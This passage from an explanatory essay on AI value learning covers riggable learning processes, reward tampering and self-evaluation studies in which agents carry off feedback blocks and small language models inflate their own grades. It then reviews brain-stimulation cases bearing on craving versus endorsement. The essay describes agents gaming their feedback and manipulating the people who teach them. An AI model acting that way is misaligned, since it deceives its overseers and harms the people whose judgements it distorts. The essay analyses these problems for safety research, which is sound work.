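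A child who knows that the parents disagree chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask, and gets a reward of 10 by asking the mother or 1 by asking the father. Now add a penalty of 1, under both reward functions, for asking the mother. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. Under the banker reward function, asking her lowers the reward from 10 to 9, and under the doctor reward function it lowers the reward from 1 to 0, so the choice is worse whichever career is right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to a guaranteed loss of this kind. They also show that every riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

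A learning process that the AI cannot rig can still teach it the wrong thing. *Learning and manipulating learning*, an essay that introduces the paper, describes an AI that wants to know whether humans prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. Asking a guard at random and believing the answer is a proper learning process because the AI discovers something that was already settled, though the answer may be false. The AI can manipulate the seemingly wiser process of working out which guard is honest before asking. If it is nearly sure that the honest guard would say "cake", and death is easier to provide, it can stop investigating before it becomes certain, or force that guard to say "death".

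### An unriggable process that an AI can still reverse

In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an AI plays chess as white or as black, and the AI's reward function gives a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the AI may take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. The chance of ending up with the reward function that rewards a win for white is one half whether or not the AI does this, so the process is unriggable. The AI still does best by swapping, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning it. The swap doesn't change the odds of each goal, but it changes which side the AI plays when pursuing that goal.

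An implant could do the same to a person. Without it, the person will want warmth if the AI meets them in winter and coolness if it meets them in summer. The implant reverses these wants. If the two seasons are equally likely, the chance that the person will want warmth is one half with or without the implant. But with it, they will want to be cold in winter and warm in summer, which is very easy to satisfy.

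Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, that produces the same average reward function after every history. An AI that maximises expected reward behaves identically under both. When the parents' answers are independent, the construction assigns $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ to the environment where both would say banker, and $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ to the environments where they disagree. After the mother says "banker", the child considers these two cases equally likely, and their average reward function is exactly $R_B$. According to *Learning and manipulating learning*, the enlarged set may have to include impossible environments.

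The theorem also implies that an uninfluenceable process isn't necessarily safe. Since the chess process is unriggable, some uninfluenceable process leads to the same behaviour, and an AI with that process would still lose its games on purpose. The definition requires that some fixed facts determine the goal, but it doesn't restrict which facts.

### Learning what someone would have said

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an AI has to maximise whatever reward function someone writes down and puts in an envelope. If the person wrote it an hour ago, the AI can't affect it. If the person will write it an hour from now, the AI can substitute its own. Designers can instead tell the AI to maximise the reward function the person would have written an hour from now if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI can still put its own reward function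 in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what the person would have written.

In general, the designer picks a default policy $\pi$, and the rule becomes

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\,P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

For each environment, this method computes the histories that would follow from the default policy and applies the original learning process to them. The AI then pursues the resulting reward function, which does not depend on the AI's actual actions.

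Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid based on the career example. The agent starts next to the father and two squares away from the mother, with money on one side and a stethoscope on the other. The money is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor's, and each turn subtracts 0.1. An ordinary agent learns from the parent it asks first. Until then, it treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so its correct reward function is whatever she would say. The researchers trained each agent 1,000 times in each setting. In the table, the ordinary agent's true score is based on the mother's answer.

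| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Score it gives itself | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

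In the first row, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say, but her answer doesn't count until she gives it. The second row is more worrying because the agent avoids asking either parent. It knows that both would say doctor, which would take away its half-claim to the money. An AI that expected the person to refuse the implant could avoid asking about it for the same reason.

For the implant, a counterfactual rule could use the answer the person would give in a month if the AI did nothing. That answer would be no, and the AI couldn't change it by operating. But the rule removes only the AI's own influence. If a clinic would have fitted the device anyway, the person would be stimulated and say yes even under the default policy of doing nothing. Designers choose whose judgement counts when they choose the default policy, much as the grid's designers chose the mother.

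The rule also has to be right from the start. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and that even "asking a parent" requires defining "asking" and "parent".

### Routes from an action to a reward

Everitt and colleagues find the same structure by drawing causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An AI can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the AI's actions to its reward. The absence of a path rules out the incentive, while its presence shows only that the incentive may exist. When people train the reward function as the AI acts, there are two kinds of path:

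$$\text{action} \to \text{state of the world} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{action} \to \text{reward function} \to \text{reward}$$

Designers want the AI to earn reward by improving the state of the world. If it can also change the reward function, doing so may be an easier way to earn reward.

In their example, the user wants diamonds in a goal area on a grid, but the AI starts with a reward function that wrongly favours rocks. Walking past the user corrects the reward function. The AI can also step on two tiles that reset the values of rocks and diamonds. A standard reinforcement learner sets both values to 1 and collects everything.

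One remedy is to reverse Dewey's choice and have the AI judge every future by its present reward function. The AI then gains nothing from having an easier reward function later. But if it takes into account that a different reward function would change its later behaviour, it will protect its present one. In the grid, it therefore avoids the user and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues' alternative version plans as if its present reward function would govern all its future actions. It neither seeks nor avoids changes, so it passes the user and ends up gathering diamonds. Neither version would give a person the implant while its present reward function counts the implant as bad.

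**Direct learning**, the approach behind assistance games, removes the path through the reward function by making the user's intended reward function $\Theta_*$ a hidden fact that the AI's actions don't affect. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the AI's only reason to influence the evidence the user provides is to make it more informative. One condition is that the evidence has no direct effect on the rest of the world. The implant could easily violate this condition, since a patient's yes might also persuade a surgeon to operate, which would give the AI another reason to obtain that yes.

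Direct learning also depends on a correct likelihood, the probability of each piece of evidence given what the user intends and what the AI has done. The designer has to supply this likelihood, because the AI never observes $\Theta_*$ and so can't learn it from experience. Everitt and colleagues note that the usual assumption that people behave roughly rationally doesn't hold for evidence the AI has tampered with. For the implant, the designer has to include the same correction as in the heroin model, or the AI may mistake a yes caused by stimulation for a sincere one.

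**Counterfactual reward functions** do not require this likelihood. The AI instead predicts how people would have trained its reward function under a safe default policy, which must have little influence on them. It can learn to predict this if people form and express judgements through a stable process that works the same way in the actual world and the imagined one. Everitt and colleagues add that such an AI may ignore a real correction that people would not have made under the default policy. The severely depressed patient is later grateful only because of the treatment, so the AI follows the patient's refusal.

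Neither approach removes the AI's reason to gather information. Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcefully interrogate the user. It might well have a reason to give people a drug that makes them talk, though it would have no reason to use an implant that makes them agree.

They suggest combining an uninfluenceable process with indifference to changes in the process itself, so that people can replace it if it causes trouble and the AI has no reason to stop them.

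### Permitting only actions that leave beliefs balanced

The test that Everitt and Hutter apply to each action has a precise form. Let $B(r \mid s)$ be the probability the agent gives to its sensor reporting reward $r$ in state $s$, including any effect of tampering, and let $C(r \mid s)$ be the probability it gives to the state really deserving that reward. The agent may take an action only if

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

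for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to.

Everitt and Hutter prove that any permitted action leaves the agent's expected beliefs about utility where they were. This is a version of a principle that Armstrong proposed in 2015. They compare it to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should change your mind about whether you have any, but deciding to look should not, and tampering is like opening the door with a picture of milk held in front of your eyes. Under the constraint, the value of an action becomes

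$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The reported reward no longer appears in the calculation, so the agent judges outcomes by its current beliefs about utility. Without the constraint, its value is the same as an ordinary reinforcement learner's.

They also ran a toy simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five world conditions with one of four sensor settings. The sensor could be accurate, inverted, or stuck at the lowest or highest reward. The ordinary learner always chose a state with the sensor stuck at the highest reward. For most parameter settings, the constraint limited the other agent to states with an accurate sensor.

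When the reward is the person's yes, the constraint forbids the implant as long as the agent doubts that the person truly values it. But suppose the agent thinks the person's utility function is very probably like the compound one in the heroin model, under which the person values stimulation once they have the device. $C$ then predicts a yes as confidently as $B$ does, and the constraint permits the implant.

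The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how designers could ensure this in general. The constraint does not prevent accidental tampering or tampering by someone else.

### When the fixed rule accepts stimulated approval

A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* objected that an uninfluenceable AI may still drug the person who teaches it. Suppose its reward function measures how much the teacher smiles, and the learning process gives this function a probability of 1 after every history. The AI can't rig the learning process, since it will have the same reward function whatever it does. But it still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with something that makes them smile.

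The objection applies directly to the implant. Suppose the designer fixes the AI's goal as the total approval the person reports over the next year, on a scale from 0 to 10 each day. Without the device the person would average 5, and with it they would report 10 every day. Implanting the device earns the AI about 3,650 points instead of 1,825. The AI operates because stimulation is the most effective way to achieve the goal it already has, whereas Dewey's agent might operate to get an easier goal.

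In terms of Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, the designer has removed the path through the reward function but left the path through the state of the world, which includes the person's brain. Designers can't remove this second path, because an AI that does anything useful for someone will affect their brain, even if it only makes their breakfast more enjoyable.

The remedies therefore remove one incentive. An AI with an uninfluenceable learning process has no reason to stimulate someone to change the goals it will learn. It may still have other reasons, depending on how the fixed rule treats approval that stimulation produces. In the easy version of the implant case, the designer could write a rule that discounts any approval the person gives while craving the next pulse. In the hard version, the mathematics of learning doesn't help the designer decide whether the approval should count.

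The commenter proposed modelling the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment and removing the AI's incentive to influence that part. This targets the right path, although someone would still have to say which influences on a mind are acceptable.

### Experiments with systems that can affect their own feedback

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built *REALab*, a simulated world, at DeepMind to observe tampering directly. Standard simulations deliver reward through a channel that the agent can't alter. In REALab, the positions of blocks on the floor store the feedback, and an agent can pick the blocks up. There are usually two blocks, and the distance between them along one axis gives the feedback value. Moving one block corrupts the feedback until the next update, and moving the other corrupts it permanently.

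In Kumar and colleagues' main example, the blocks stand for a person. An automated assistant learns from its user's ratings, and moving a block represents changing the user's preferences or what the user reports. The true reward is the user's satisfaction according to idealised preferences from before any manipulation, so later preferences don't count, by assumption.

Kumar and colleagues describe three agents on a task where small apples are worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The agent that learned from rewards ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks, which it carried off. The agent that imitated demonstrations collected apples and left the blocks alone, though it did somewhat worse than its demonstrator. In theory, it could have altered the feedback to make the demonstrations easier to copy, but the researchers did not observe this.

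The remaining agent received advice on the long-term value of each possible action, and at every step chose the action with the highest rating it expected to see. It collected apples as intended until one of them brought it next to a block, which it then picked up and carried around. It did not plan to tamper and would not cross the room to do so, but it tampered when that took only a single step. An assistant that talks to its user all day is always within one step of influencing them. Kumar and colleagues likewise think that tampering is harder to avoid when a task requires talking with the supervisor than when it involves only inanimate objects.

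These observations are qualitative, and Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell an agent that actively tampers with its feedback from one that merely fails to keep it intact. They recommend measuring both corruption and the agent's performance and comparing them with a baseline.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave language models control over their own rewards. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In another, it also graded its own answer, but an external measure of quality determined the reward. In a control condition, it gave no grades. The two self-grading conditions used the same prompt, so any difference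 between them should come from whether the grade determined the reward.

The prediction of inflated grades came from a short proof. If manipulation always earns the maximum reward of 1 and honest work earns at most $r < 1$, then an agent gains at least $1 - r$ by choosing manipulation, however little it cares about the future.

The effect was largest on summaries. When Llama's own grades set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control group. On average, grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so more than half of the inflation was overconfidence that didn't depend on the reward. For film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, grades that set the reward exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20. Mistral reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic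 while inflating its grades, so a system can learn its task and tamper with its feedback at the same time.

Africa and Ting tested only two small models and the simplest form of manipulation, writing down a higher number. They conclude that separating grades from rewards removes the immediate incentive to inflate grades at this scale. But they warn that more capable models might inflate their grades anyway if they inferred that people use those grades to decide whether to trust or deploy them. Neither they nor Kumar and colleagues studied people whose judgement an AI had changed, and training with simulated users comes closer to that.

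## What direct stimulation does to people's wants and judgements

The earlier examples assumed that a person who objects to a brain implant would come to approve of it once they had it. Brain stimulation in animals and patients provides some evidence about whether this is realistic. Researchers have stimulated the reward systems of animals since the 1950s. Surgeons now treat Parkinson's disease, and more experimentally some psychiatric illnesses, with deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send small currents to a chosen part of the brain. Reports from this work leave little doubt that stimulation can make someone crave more of it, but there is much less evidence that it can change what they endorse.

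### Animals that work for a current

James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place in an open enclosure where it had received electrical brain stimulation. He and Peter Milner built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, and the rat worked for it energetically and persistently. They published the discovery in 1954. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a later article on treating depression, notes that nobody definitively verified the electrode's position, although X-rays suggested the tip lay in or near the septal area, deep in the front of the brain. Later mapping showed that rats press levers especially vigorously for stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres in the reward system.

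*Dopamine and Beyond* reports that rats will pursue this stimulation over food and water, and that a recent burst makes them work harder for the next one. In *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption* (2024), rats licked an empty bottle to earn stimulation of the central amygdala.

The behaviour depends on the current, at least over short periods. *Olfactory tubercle stimulation alters odor preference behavior* describes eight mice that could stimulate themselves by touching a pad. When the researchers switched off the stimulation for 15 minutes, seven touched the pad less.

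None of this shows why an animal presses the lever. The current might feel good, or it might create an urge to press it that brings little pleasure. A rat also can't say whether it approves of being stimulated.

### Wanting and liking

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, suggested that the brain chemical dopamine gives rewards "incentive salience", a pull that makes an animal pursue them. They argued that dopamine produces neither the pleasure of a reward nor the learning that follows it. They call the pull "wanting", in quotation marks because, as *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains, it need not involve a conscious goal.

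Researchers measure liking in rats by watching their faces and paws. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and gape when they taste something disgusting. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* lists three separate tests for wanting: whether the animal approaches a cue for the reward, whether it will work to obtain the cue alone, and whether the cue makes it try harder for the reward.

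The essay *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* collects evidence that measures of wanting and liking can diverge. Mice with raised dopamine levels work harder for sweet food but don't show stronger signs of enjoying it. In people, dopamine-blocking drugs and diets that deplete dopamine reduce the desire for amphetamine and cocaine but leave the pleasure intact. When a drug raises someone's dopamine, the size of the rise correlates well with how much they say they want more of the drug, but not with how much they say they like it.

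Dopamine agonists, drugs that relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by mimicking dopamine, can also cause patients to start gambling or shopping compulsively. The compulsion alone doesn't show whether these patients endorse what they are doing.

### Rats that sought a cue they had learned to avoid

Wanting can also separate from what an animal has learned to expect. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, demonstrated this with 12 rats. (This is Mike Robinson, whereas Berridge's co-author in 1998 was Terry Robinson.)

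Each rat had a tube in its mouth through which the researchers delivered liquid. A metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then the rat received a dose of water about three times as salty as the sea. Sugar water followed a second lever, and nothing followed a third. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

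The researchers then gave the rats injections that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid, so no rat had tasted salt in this new state. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled the salt lever the first time it appeared, and they pressed it over ten times as much as on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the other levers barely changed. After several days with enough salt, the rats partly went back to avoiding the salt lever, even though they had not tasted the very salty water again.

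A learner that relied only on past rewards would have kept avoiding the lever. Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a formula that adjusts what the rat has learned to suit its current state:

$$\tilde V(s_t) = (r_t + \log \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the value the rat has learned to attach to the cue, $V(s_{t+1})$ is its value estimate for what comes next, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later events. The factor $\kappa$ represents the brain's current state. When that state matches the one during training, $\kappa$ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. Suppose the learned value is −2 and nothing of value comes next. If the lack of salt raises $\kappa$ to 20, the sum becomes $-2 + \ln 20 \approx 1$, and the lever attracts the rat. Multiplying the learned value by a positive factor instead could make the lever more or less repulsive but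 never attractive.

The experiment does not separate wanting from liking, because liking changed too. Over 80 per cent of the rats made some of the facial movements of pleasure when they saw the lever. When the rats tasted the salty water again, they made 40 times as many of these movements as on any previous day. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found a similar reversal in dopamine neurons. In normal rats, a taste of salt lowered the activity of these neurons below its usual level, but after salt depletion it produced larger peaks than sugar did.

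Lack of salt is also a natural need, and the rats were right to want salt. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes a similar effect of hunger on food and its cues. Robinson and Berridge extend the salt result to addiction by analogy. They reason that if a change in brain state can make a disgusting cue attractive, drugs could make a pleasant cue irresistible, or make someone want a drug they know they will not enjoy.

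They also contrast their result with earlier experiments in which rats short of salt had to choose actions based on remembered outcomes. Those rats failed to infer that salt had become more valuable, and they changed their choices only after tasting it again. So the pull of a cue can change before the animal's more deliberate evaluation does. Rats don't endorse their wants in the human sense, but this order resembles a person craving something before they have changed their mind about it.

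Berridge and Aldridge distinguish decision utility, the value a person gives something when choosing it, from the utility the person predicts, experiences and remembers. They attribute sudden cravings to decision utility. This is a serious problem for an AI that infers values from behaviour, because it counts the craving at full strength even if the person expects no pleasure from giving in to it.

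### Compulsive use of a pain stimulator

People, unlike rats, can say what they think of their cravings. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in the right side of her thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays sensation. Doctors had implanted the electrode to relieve chronic pain, and she controlled the current herself. She found that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations.

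Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reproduces the report's description of her self-stimulation. She found the effect strongest with continuous current at three-quarters of the maximum, and often added short bursts at full strength. At the worst point she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. She carried on despite episodes of an abnormally fast heartbeat, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged others to limit her access to it, but each time she demanded it back after a short break.

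She seems to have craved the stimulation without endorsing it. She knew what the stimulator did to her, and she asked for limits despite the craving. Hers is therefore the closest real case to the easy version of the device example, in which a craving can be mistaken for endorsement. An AI that observed only her use of the dial would conclude that she valued stimulation above her family. If it also listened to her, it would hear two contradictory requests and would still need a reason to attribute one of them to the craving.

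The short breaks did not end the craving. It's hard to know how much to trust what she said while the current was on, because Portenoy and colleagues found that stimulation impaired her verbal abilities and weakened the left side of her body. They concluded that addiction to deep brain stimulation is possible. A single case is enough to establish that, though it can't show how often such addiction happens.

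Mind Hacks also mentions a 2005 case report of a man with Parkinson's disease who had an electrode in his right subthalamic nucleus, a small brain region that helps control movement. He found that switching the device on and off gave him a "morphine like" sensation, and he became fond of it.

### A patient who asked to be a little happier

Another patient made a calmer request. In 2012 the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues described a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Surgeons had placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system, and the treatment had worked fairly well. The science writer Lone Frank gives a detailed account of what happened when he came in for a new battery, in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*

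Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked the man to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10. At 1 volt his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8, and at 2 volts they were 3 and 6. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10 and his anxiety disappeared. He compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts he called it "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. They agreed on 3 volts, which left him roughly normal on both scales.

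The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up. He said he felt fine but needed to be "a little happier" over the next few weeks. Synofzik refused and explained why permanent rapture might be unhealthy, and the man eventually gave in. He later stopped coming to his check-ups.

The man's request looks more like endorsement than the behaviour of the woman with the pain stimulator. He made it at 3 volts, in an ordinary mood and a day after the high. He also distinguished between levels of stimulation, finding 5 volts too much. But the device was still running when he asked, and he had just experienced the best setting of his life. Nobody tested whether he would still have wanted more with the current off. His wish for more lasted at least overnight, even though his mood changed with the voltage.

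The wish may also have had a medical explanation. Anxiety was one of the illnesses that had led him to have the electrodes, and it vanished at 4 volts. He could have asked for more of an effective treatment without having acquired a new value.

### When patients do not notice the change

Stimulation can also affect a person's view of their own condition. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two people with Parkinson's disease and no previous mood disorder. Their movement improved dramatically, and they neither complained of side effects nor noticed any change in mood. But their families reported harmful behaviour typical of hypomania, a milder form of mania. The hypomania went away after doctors adjusted the stimulation.

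Before that adjustment, these patients would have sincerely given an AI favourable answers about their treatment. They did not know that the stimulation had altered their mood, so they were not hiding a craving. To detect the change, the AI would have had to ask their families or compare the patients' behaviour with what it had been before.

*Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a longer-lasting change in one man. His mania continued after the current stopped, and he had to stay in hospital as an involuntary patient. After six weeks his doctors discharged him on lithium. He and his family asked for the device to be turned back on, and the doctors gradually returned the stimulation to its earlier level. His positive mood came back without the mania, but he never accepted that the stimulation had caused the episode or that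 he had been psychiatrically unwell.

His case matters because his judgement outlasted the state that seems to have produced it. Neither switching off the device nor recovering from the mania restored the view that his doctors thought correct. But the judgement was about whether he had been ill, and someone can be wrong about that without having changed what they value. His request for the device is also weak evidence, because the device controlled his Parkinson's symptoms and his family wanted him to have it.

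*Mania Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Toker Ugurlu et al., 2014) cites rates of up to 4 per cent for acute hypomania after surgery, compared with 8 per cent for depression and as much as 41 per cent for cognitive deficits. Most patients therefore do not become euphoric, and cognitive deficits may be a more common reason to doubt their answers.

### A choice made with the stimulator off

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004), a Dutch case report, describes the best attempt to separate a patient's judgement from the stimulation. The patient was a 62-year-old man who had received electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus three years earlier for advanced Parkinson's disease. The stimulation had made him manic, and a mood stabiliser did not help. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts. He was no longer competent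 to make decisions about his treatment.

His doctors could restore his insight by changing the stimulation, but his Parkinson's symptoms then became much worse. In a later retelling, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) add that the room for adjustment kept shrinking as the disease progressed. He therefore had to choose between being lucid but severely disabled and being manic but able to move better. The doctors asked him to decide with the stimulator off, when they judged him competent, and he chose stimulation despite the mania.

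This case resembles the hard version of the device example, since the person still approves when he reflects with the current off. But the treatment let him move, which gave him a strong reason to approve that had nothing to do with enjoying mania. He might well have made the same choice if the side effect had been deafness. His answer shows that someone can soberly endorse a treatment that takes away their competence, but not that the treatment produced the endorsement.

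He had received stimulation for three years before he gave his answer, so we can't rule out that it influenced him. To find out, the doctors would have needed to ask him about the same trade-off before the operation. The mania was reversible, since his insight returned when they adjusted the current. There is a separate question of which of a patient's two judgements should be binding, which the doctors settled in practice by asking him when he was competent.

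### How far the cases reach

A direct test of the hard version would recruit healthy volunteers who objected to stimulation, stimulate them for months, switch off the device, wait for the effects to fade and then ask again whether they object. No ethics committee is likely to allow that. The people in the reports all had serious illnesses, and most had a medical reason to want their devices. Doctors also tend to publish unusual cases.

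The electrodes were in different places, too, and researchers disagree about how much the place matters. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who treats depression by stimulating a part of the cortex called area 25, told Frank that her method removes pain and does not add pleasure. One of her patients, who had once had a drinking problem, went home and waited for a euphoria that never came. Mayberg predicts that people with electrodes in the reward system will demand more and more current. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who stimulates the medial forebrain bundle, replied that his team had never seen hypomania in these patients, and that the worst reaction to too much current was a tingling feeling, as if from too much coffee. Rats press vigorously for stimulation of this same tract, so the animal experiments may be a poor guide to what a person with an electrode there will crave. Both researchers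 have a method to defend, though, and they made these remarks to a journalist.

In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in a 24-year-old gay man with a history of suicidal depression, and tested whether pleasurable stimulation would lead him to have sex with a female prostitute. Mind Hacks describes the man as consenting and the study as infamous. Heath had chosen in advance the change he wanted in a very vulnerable patient, so the outcome is poor evidence of what the patient came to endorse.

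Better measurements could settle some of these doubts. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that brain data can distinguish two explanations of the same choices when the explanations predict different brain signals. For example, a recording might show that a cue triggered the woman's use of the dial, which would support the view that it was a compulsion. That would help with the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, that behaviour alone fits many combinations of values and mistakes. But researchers have to know what the signal represents and limit the explanations they consider.

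Even then, Zhu argues, no measurement can determine which choices count towards a person's welfare. Someone who describes one brain pattern as a true valuation and another as a distorted one has already decided which choices count. Zhu extends the argument to artificial agents trained on human feedback, whose internal reward signals are quantities in a computation and can't serve as a standard of welfare either.

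## How reward in a modelled human differs from reward in a brain

The patients with electrodes all had a reward system that the current could stimulate. A value-learning AI will usually consult a model of a person instead, and some models have no equivalent of that system.

### What stimulation means in four kinds of model

A **brain emulation** would simulate a person's brain in enough detail to reproduce its cells and chemistry. Nobody has built one of a human brain. To stimulate its reward system, an operator would add a simulated current where an electrode would go, or raise the simulated dopamine, and the effects would spread as they do in a person. If the emulation is accurate, it will develop the same cravings, tolerance and changes of mind as the person would.

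A **cognitive model** is much smaller. It is a program with a few variables that stand for psychological quantities, such as the reward a person has just received and the reward they expect next. An operator can increase the reward by typing in a larger number. The simulated person's next action depends on the equations that use this number, and modellers disagree about those equations.

A language model imitating a person has no such variable. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes explains the difference in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. People imitate others because they want to, and what they want depends on what has rewarded them before. You may try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, but avoid it if someone you despise does. A language model fresh from its initial training on text has learned which words tend to follow which, and it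 produces them without any desire to imitate.

Suppose an AI asks such a model to answer as the person would a month after getting the implant. The network writes what someone in that position would probably write, based on whatever its training text contained about implants, drugs and regret. Different wording may produce a different answer. Developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning, but that reward shapes how the network answers and isn't the reward of the person being imitated.

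A **reward model** that only outputs a score receives no reward itself, so an AI can only look for inputs that raise the score.

"Stimulating the simulated person's reward" therefore has a literal meaning only for the emulation and the cognitive model. With the other two, an AI can get a yes that sounds like it came from a stimulated person, even though no real or simulated person was stimulated.

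### Learning from errors in prediction

Many cognitive models learn from prediction errors. They compare the expected result with the actual one, and move the expectation part of the way towards the actual result. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, gives the example of a soda machine. If you pay for one can and get two, you become keener to use the machine again. If you get nothing, you become less keen. If you get one can, you enjoy the drink but learn nothing.

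When a learner moves from situation $S$ to situation $S'$ and receives reward $R$, the error $\delta$ and the new value estimate are

$$\delta = \gamma\,[R + V(S')] - V(S)$$

$$V(S) \leftarrow V(S) + \eta\,\delta$$

Here $\gamma$ reduces the weight of delayed rewards, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that the learner corrects each time. In the 1990s neuroscientists noticed that the firing of dopamine cells behaves much like $\delta$. The cells fire in a burst after a surprising reward, but not after one that a cue has predicted. Once $V$ matches the reward, the error $\delta$ is zero and $V$ stops rising.

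Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the brain expected the drug. In 2004 Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, represented this by adding a surge $D$ to the error and preventing the error from ever falling below $D$:

$$\delta = \max\{\gamma\,[R + V(S')] - V(S) + D,\; D\}$$

Suppose one cue always comes before a sweet and another before a drug. Both bring an ordinary reward of 1, but the drug also brings a surge of 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.5, no discounting and nothing of value afterwards, ten trials go as follows. (The numbers are illustrative.)

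| Trial | Error with the sweet | Value of the sweet's cue | Error with the drug | Value of the drug's cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.875 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.938 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.969 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.984 | 0.20 | 1.35 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.992 | 0.20 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.996 | 0.20 | 1.55 |
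| 9 | 0.004 | 0.998 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.999 | 0.20 | 1.75 |

The sweet's cue levels off at 1. The drug's cue keeps gaining 0.1 per trial, and would reach 10.75 after a hundred.

This depends on the minimum error. If the surge only made the drug more rewarding, the error would be $1.2 - V$ and the value would level off at 1.2. If a modeller represents the brain implant as a large reward, the simulated person will still prefer anything they value more, but if the modeller represents it as an error that learning can't cancel, its value will eventually exceed that of any alternative with a fixed value. With the numbers above, the two versions give identical values for the first three trials, so the modeller couldn't tell from a brief exposure which one is right.

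Redish's own simulations used a surge of only 0.025 alongside a reward of 1. The ordinary reward accounts for early use, and the compulsion builds up slowly. The more often a simulated agent had taken the drug, the larger the alternative reward needed to draw it away. Raising the price reduced drug-taking less than it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards.

Redish thought it highly unlikely that the value really grows without limit, because the body compensates for drugs. When he made dopamine about 1 per cent less effective after every dose, the agents behaved similarly but all the values stayed finite.

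A person who would give up anything for what they want isn't necessarily acting from compulsion, either. Redish mentions the poet Osip Mandelstam, who kept writing after Stalin sent him to the gulag. A modelled human that would give up anything to keep the implant might resemble an addict or a poet, and we can't tell which from the equation.

### What happened when researchers tested the drug model

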